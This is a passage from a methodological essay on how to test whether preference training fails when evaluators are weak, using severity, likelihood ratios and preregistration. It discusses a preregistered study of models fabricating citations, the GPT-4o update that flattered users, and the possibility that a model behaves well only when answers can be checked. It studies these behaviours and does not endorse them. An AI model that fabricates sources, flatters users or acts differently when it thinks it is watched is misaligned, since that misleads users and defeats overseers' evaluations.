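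When no theory specifies the smallest effect that matters, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that researchers have the resources to detect. That is sensible for a first study of a new subject, but in this dispute it would make what counts as widening depend on a laboratory's budget.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2025) argues more generally in *Severe Testing* that data support a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a test it would probably have failed if it were false. She calls such a test severe and calculates severity after the result is known. If W were 9, the sample study's result would be above 1 point about 99% of the time. An observed W of 1 is therefore strong evidence that W is below 9, but weak evidence that W is below 3, because a true W of 3 would produce a result above 1 only 71% of the time.

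A much smaller study, with an interval of 20 points either side, might also produce a W of 1. But if the true value were 9, that study would still produce a W of 1 or less about 25% of the time. An optimist who cited it as proof that the gap does not widen would be relying on a study that could easily have missed widening.

Positive results need the same scrutiny. Mayo describes the eclipse tests as messier than Popper does. Newton's theory could also explain some bending of starlight, about half as much as Einstein's, so astronomers had to show that the shift was too large for Newton's theory. Newton's defenders then proposed other causes, many of which fitted the data better than Einstein's prediction did, and astronomers had to refute each one. Mayo dates the first stringent estimate of the effect to radio measurements in the 1960s. If the sample study found widening, researchers would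 likewise have to rule out other causes. For example, weaker evaluators also give noisier preferences, and the noise itself might make a model's errors harder to follow.

### What vagueness costs

Suppose a pessimist gives widening a probability of 0.8 and an optimist gives it 0.3. If widening appears, the odds of the pessimist's claim against the optimist's rise by a factor of 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. If it does not appear, those odds fall by a factor of 0.7/0.2, or 3.5. These factors are called likelihood ratios. Someone who started out thinking the two claims equally probable should then give the pessimist's claim a probability of 73% in the first case and 22% in the second.

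If a defender's claim is compatible with both results and the defender assigns neither a probability, neither result counts for or against the claim, so the undecided person should stay at 50%. Even a fifty-fifty forecast would commit the defender, who would have given the actual result a higher probability than the optimist did if widening appears (0.5 against 0.3) and a lower one if it doesn't (0.5 against 0.7).

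People often count a vague claim's successes and excuse its failures. Before the experiment, the undecided person should expect widening with a probability of 55%, the average of 0.8 and 0.3. If they move to 73% when it appears but stay at 50% when it doesn't, their confidence in the claim will average 62.5% afterwards, compared with 50% for someone who counts both results properly. They can work this out before anyone trains a model, so the extra pessimism cannot have come from the evidence.

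These ratios hold only if the experiment never gives a wrong result. With 80% power and a 5% risk of a false alarm, failing to find widening counts against the pessimist by a factor of about 2.1 instead of 3.5. With 50% power, the factor is about 1.4.

Mayo objects to using likelihood ratios alone to measure how well a claim has been tested. After seeing any result, someone can invent a hypothesis that the result was bound to happen. That hypothesis fits the result perfectly, and the ratio is the same whether it was proposed before or after the result. Preregistration answers this objection because both sides commit to their probabilities beforehand.

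Her other objection, that both claims compared by a likelihood ratio may be wrong, is harder to answer. A single white swan refutes the claim that all swans are black, so it favours the claim that 90% are white by an infinite factor. Yet it hardly tests the figure of 90%. In the sample study, D might be largest with the middle group, because the model learns too little from the weakest evaluators' choices. W could then be close to zero and favour the optimist, even though training had done serious damage. The plan includes the middle group so that researchers would see this.

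### A preregistered study of fabricated citations

Naboulsi registered his study of fabricated citations in May 2026, before querying any model. The study shows how such a plan works and what can go wrong with one, though it does not test the widening version.

A third of the 900 questions have well-known sources, a third have real but little-cited sources, and a third have no correct source. Naboulsi predicted that if training rewards answers for looking well sourced, fabrication would rise fastest on questions with little-cited sources, where the incentive to fabricate is strongest. He also predicted that asking for citations would increase fabrication more in preference-trained models than in models that were only pretrained.

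The plan made it hard to explain away a failure of the first prediction. Both statistical tests had to succeed, because accepting either one, as an earlier draft did, would have raised the risk of a false positive from 5% to almost 10%. The plan also required a rise of at least 10 points, set a minimum statistical power of 80%, and gave each experiment a title to use if the result was null.

The first prediction failed because fabrication rose steeply with training, but not significantly faster on little-cited works. Naboulsi then discovered that he had tested only 12 of the 23 models in his plan, which gave the study 73% power instead of 97.5%. By his own standard, this made the null result uninformative. Before collecting more data, he specified which three models he would add and committed to reporting another null result, if the power was adequate, as evidence against the prediction.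 With 15 models the power was 83%, and the result was null again.

The confidence intervals are more informative than the power figures. With 12 models, the odds of fabrication could still have grown up to 21% more per training stage on little-cited works than on well-known ones. With 15 models, the upper limit was about 1%, which serves much the same purpose as an equivalence test. The measurements were imperfect because an AI judge labelled many of the citations. When Naboulsi checked a sample by hand, about 80% of the citations the judge had called fabricated were in fact fabricated.

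The second prediction held. In the 12-model analysis, asking for citations raised the estimated fabrication rate from 34% to 74% in trained models and lowered it from 9% to 1% in pretrained ones. But Naboulsi concedes that a model that had merely learned to follow instructions would behave the same way. The result was likely under both explanations, so it is only weak evidence for one over the other.

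He also compared this prompt with one that asked only for a longer answer, since longer answers have room for more citations. His original plan did not specify how to interpret more fabrication from the longer-answer prompt, although a pilot study had suggested that result. The first rule he added let his claim survive any result. More fabrication from the citation prompt would confirm the claim, equal amounts would leave the question open, and more from the longer-answer prompt would count as a broader kind of reward hacking. After two critical reviews of the draft identified this problem, the final rule counted a difference of −5 points or lower as a defeat for the claim.

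The rule also had to specify how to calculate the difference, because two reasonable methods gave −2 and −7 points for the same pilot data. In the main study the difference was +28 points, or +13 without a later correction to the labels, so the citation prompt produced more fabrication either way.

Rubin (2025) argues that preregistration does not help anyone assess how severe a test is if researchers may depart from the plan. Nobody knows how many departures the procedure would allow if researchers repeated it many times, so nobody can calculate its true error rate. Naboulsi's stated 5% risk is therefore no longer exact, because he made 14 amendments and added the three models after seeing the first null. But he published what he knew when he made each amendment, so readers can see that he wrote the rule about longer answers before he had the results it governed. And if he had never listed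 23 models, nobody could have noticed that 11 were missing.

### Observations that both sides expected

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before the release, the company's automated tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release.

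A pessimist can fairly say that approval rose while quality fell by OpenAI's own standard, but people could recognise the flattery. Some testers sensed before release that something was wrong, and OpenAI identified the problem within a weekend of ordinary use. The company had no pre-release test for sycophancy, but that doesn't mean it was unable to judge it. OpenAI's first explanation, quoted on its user forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

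The cause is also uncertain. The update changed the model's memory and the freshness of its data as well, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An optimist can point out that other training had restrained the problem until then. If pessimists would have given such an episode a 90% chance and optimists 75%, the likelihood ratio is only 1.2. The episode does count against the view that users' approval is a safe substitute for quality whenever people are able to judge. To test the widening version, OpenAI would have had to train one model on ratings from users who were good at spotting flattery and another on ratings from users who were bad at it.

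A chatbot's good conduct in everyday conversation is almost no evidence for or against the breakdown claim. Most people can judge a recipe or a covering letter, so both sides expect preference training to work on such tasks.

A model's success at maths is not evidence for or against the claim if its reward came from checking the answers. Released models often learn from a mixture of rewards. OpenAI says that when it chooses reward signals, it considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. Maths results are more informative in experiments like those by Zhou and by Kenton and colleagues, where the reward came from a judge's verdicts.

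### Carrying a result to more capable models

Suppose the sample study finds a W of 12. That result concerns one model and evaluators who pick the right answer at least 60% of the time. To apply it to a model that outperforms every physicist, people need a bridging assumption, which states how results from the two cases are related.

The simplest bridging assumption is that D depends on evaluator competence and the amount of training, but not on the model's capability. If so, novices judging a current model can stand in for the best physicists judging a far more capable one, as long as both groups pick the right answer equally often.

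Pessimists will probably want the stronger assumption that a more capable model causes a larger D at the same level of competence, because it can find more persuasive errors. Pan and colleagues' simulations give this some support, since some failures appeared only in more capable agents. Optimists might assume that D stays the same or shrinks, because more capable models learn good habits more thoroughly. The closest evidence for this is that Gao and colleagues' larger model over-optimised no sooner than their smaller one, but the study compared only two sizes.

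Both assumptions can be tested over a limited range. Researchers could train three models, each with ten times the computing power of the one before, and give each a group of evaluators with 70% competence on that model's outputs. The pessimist might register a prediction that D will rise by at least 4 points from each model to the next, and the optimist a prediction that it will rise by less than 4 each time. Values of 6, 11 and 17 would refute the optimist's assumption, and values of 6, 7 and 6 would refute the pessimist's. Neither result would prove that the pattern continues beyond the third model.

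Whichever assumption people choose, they have to apply it to good and bad results alike. Anyone who treats widening in a small model as a warning about superhuman models must also treat a well-powered null result as some reassurance, and vice versa.

The trend across the three groups can't simply be extended in a straight line to lower levels of competence. D may shrink as evaluators get closer to guessing, and the sample study has no group whose competence is below 50% because of a tempting mistake.

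A model might also learn to recognise when researchers can check its answers and behave well only then, which would make every earlier trend misleading. A pessimist who expects this should name a test that would reveal it, such as checking whether false approval rises only when the prompt suggests that nobody has an answer key. An optimist should say how large a rise would make them stop extrapolating from weaker models.
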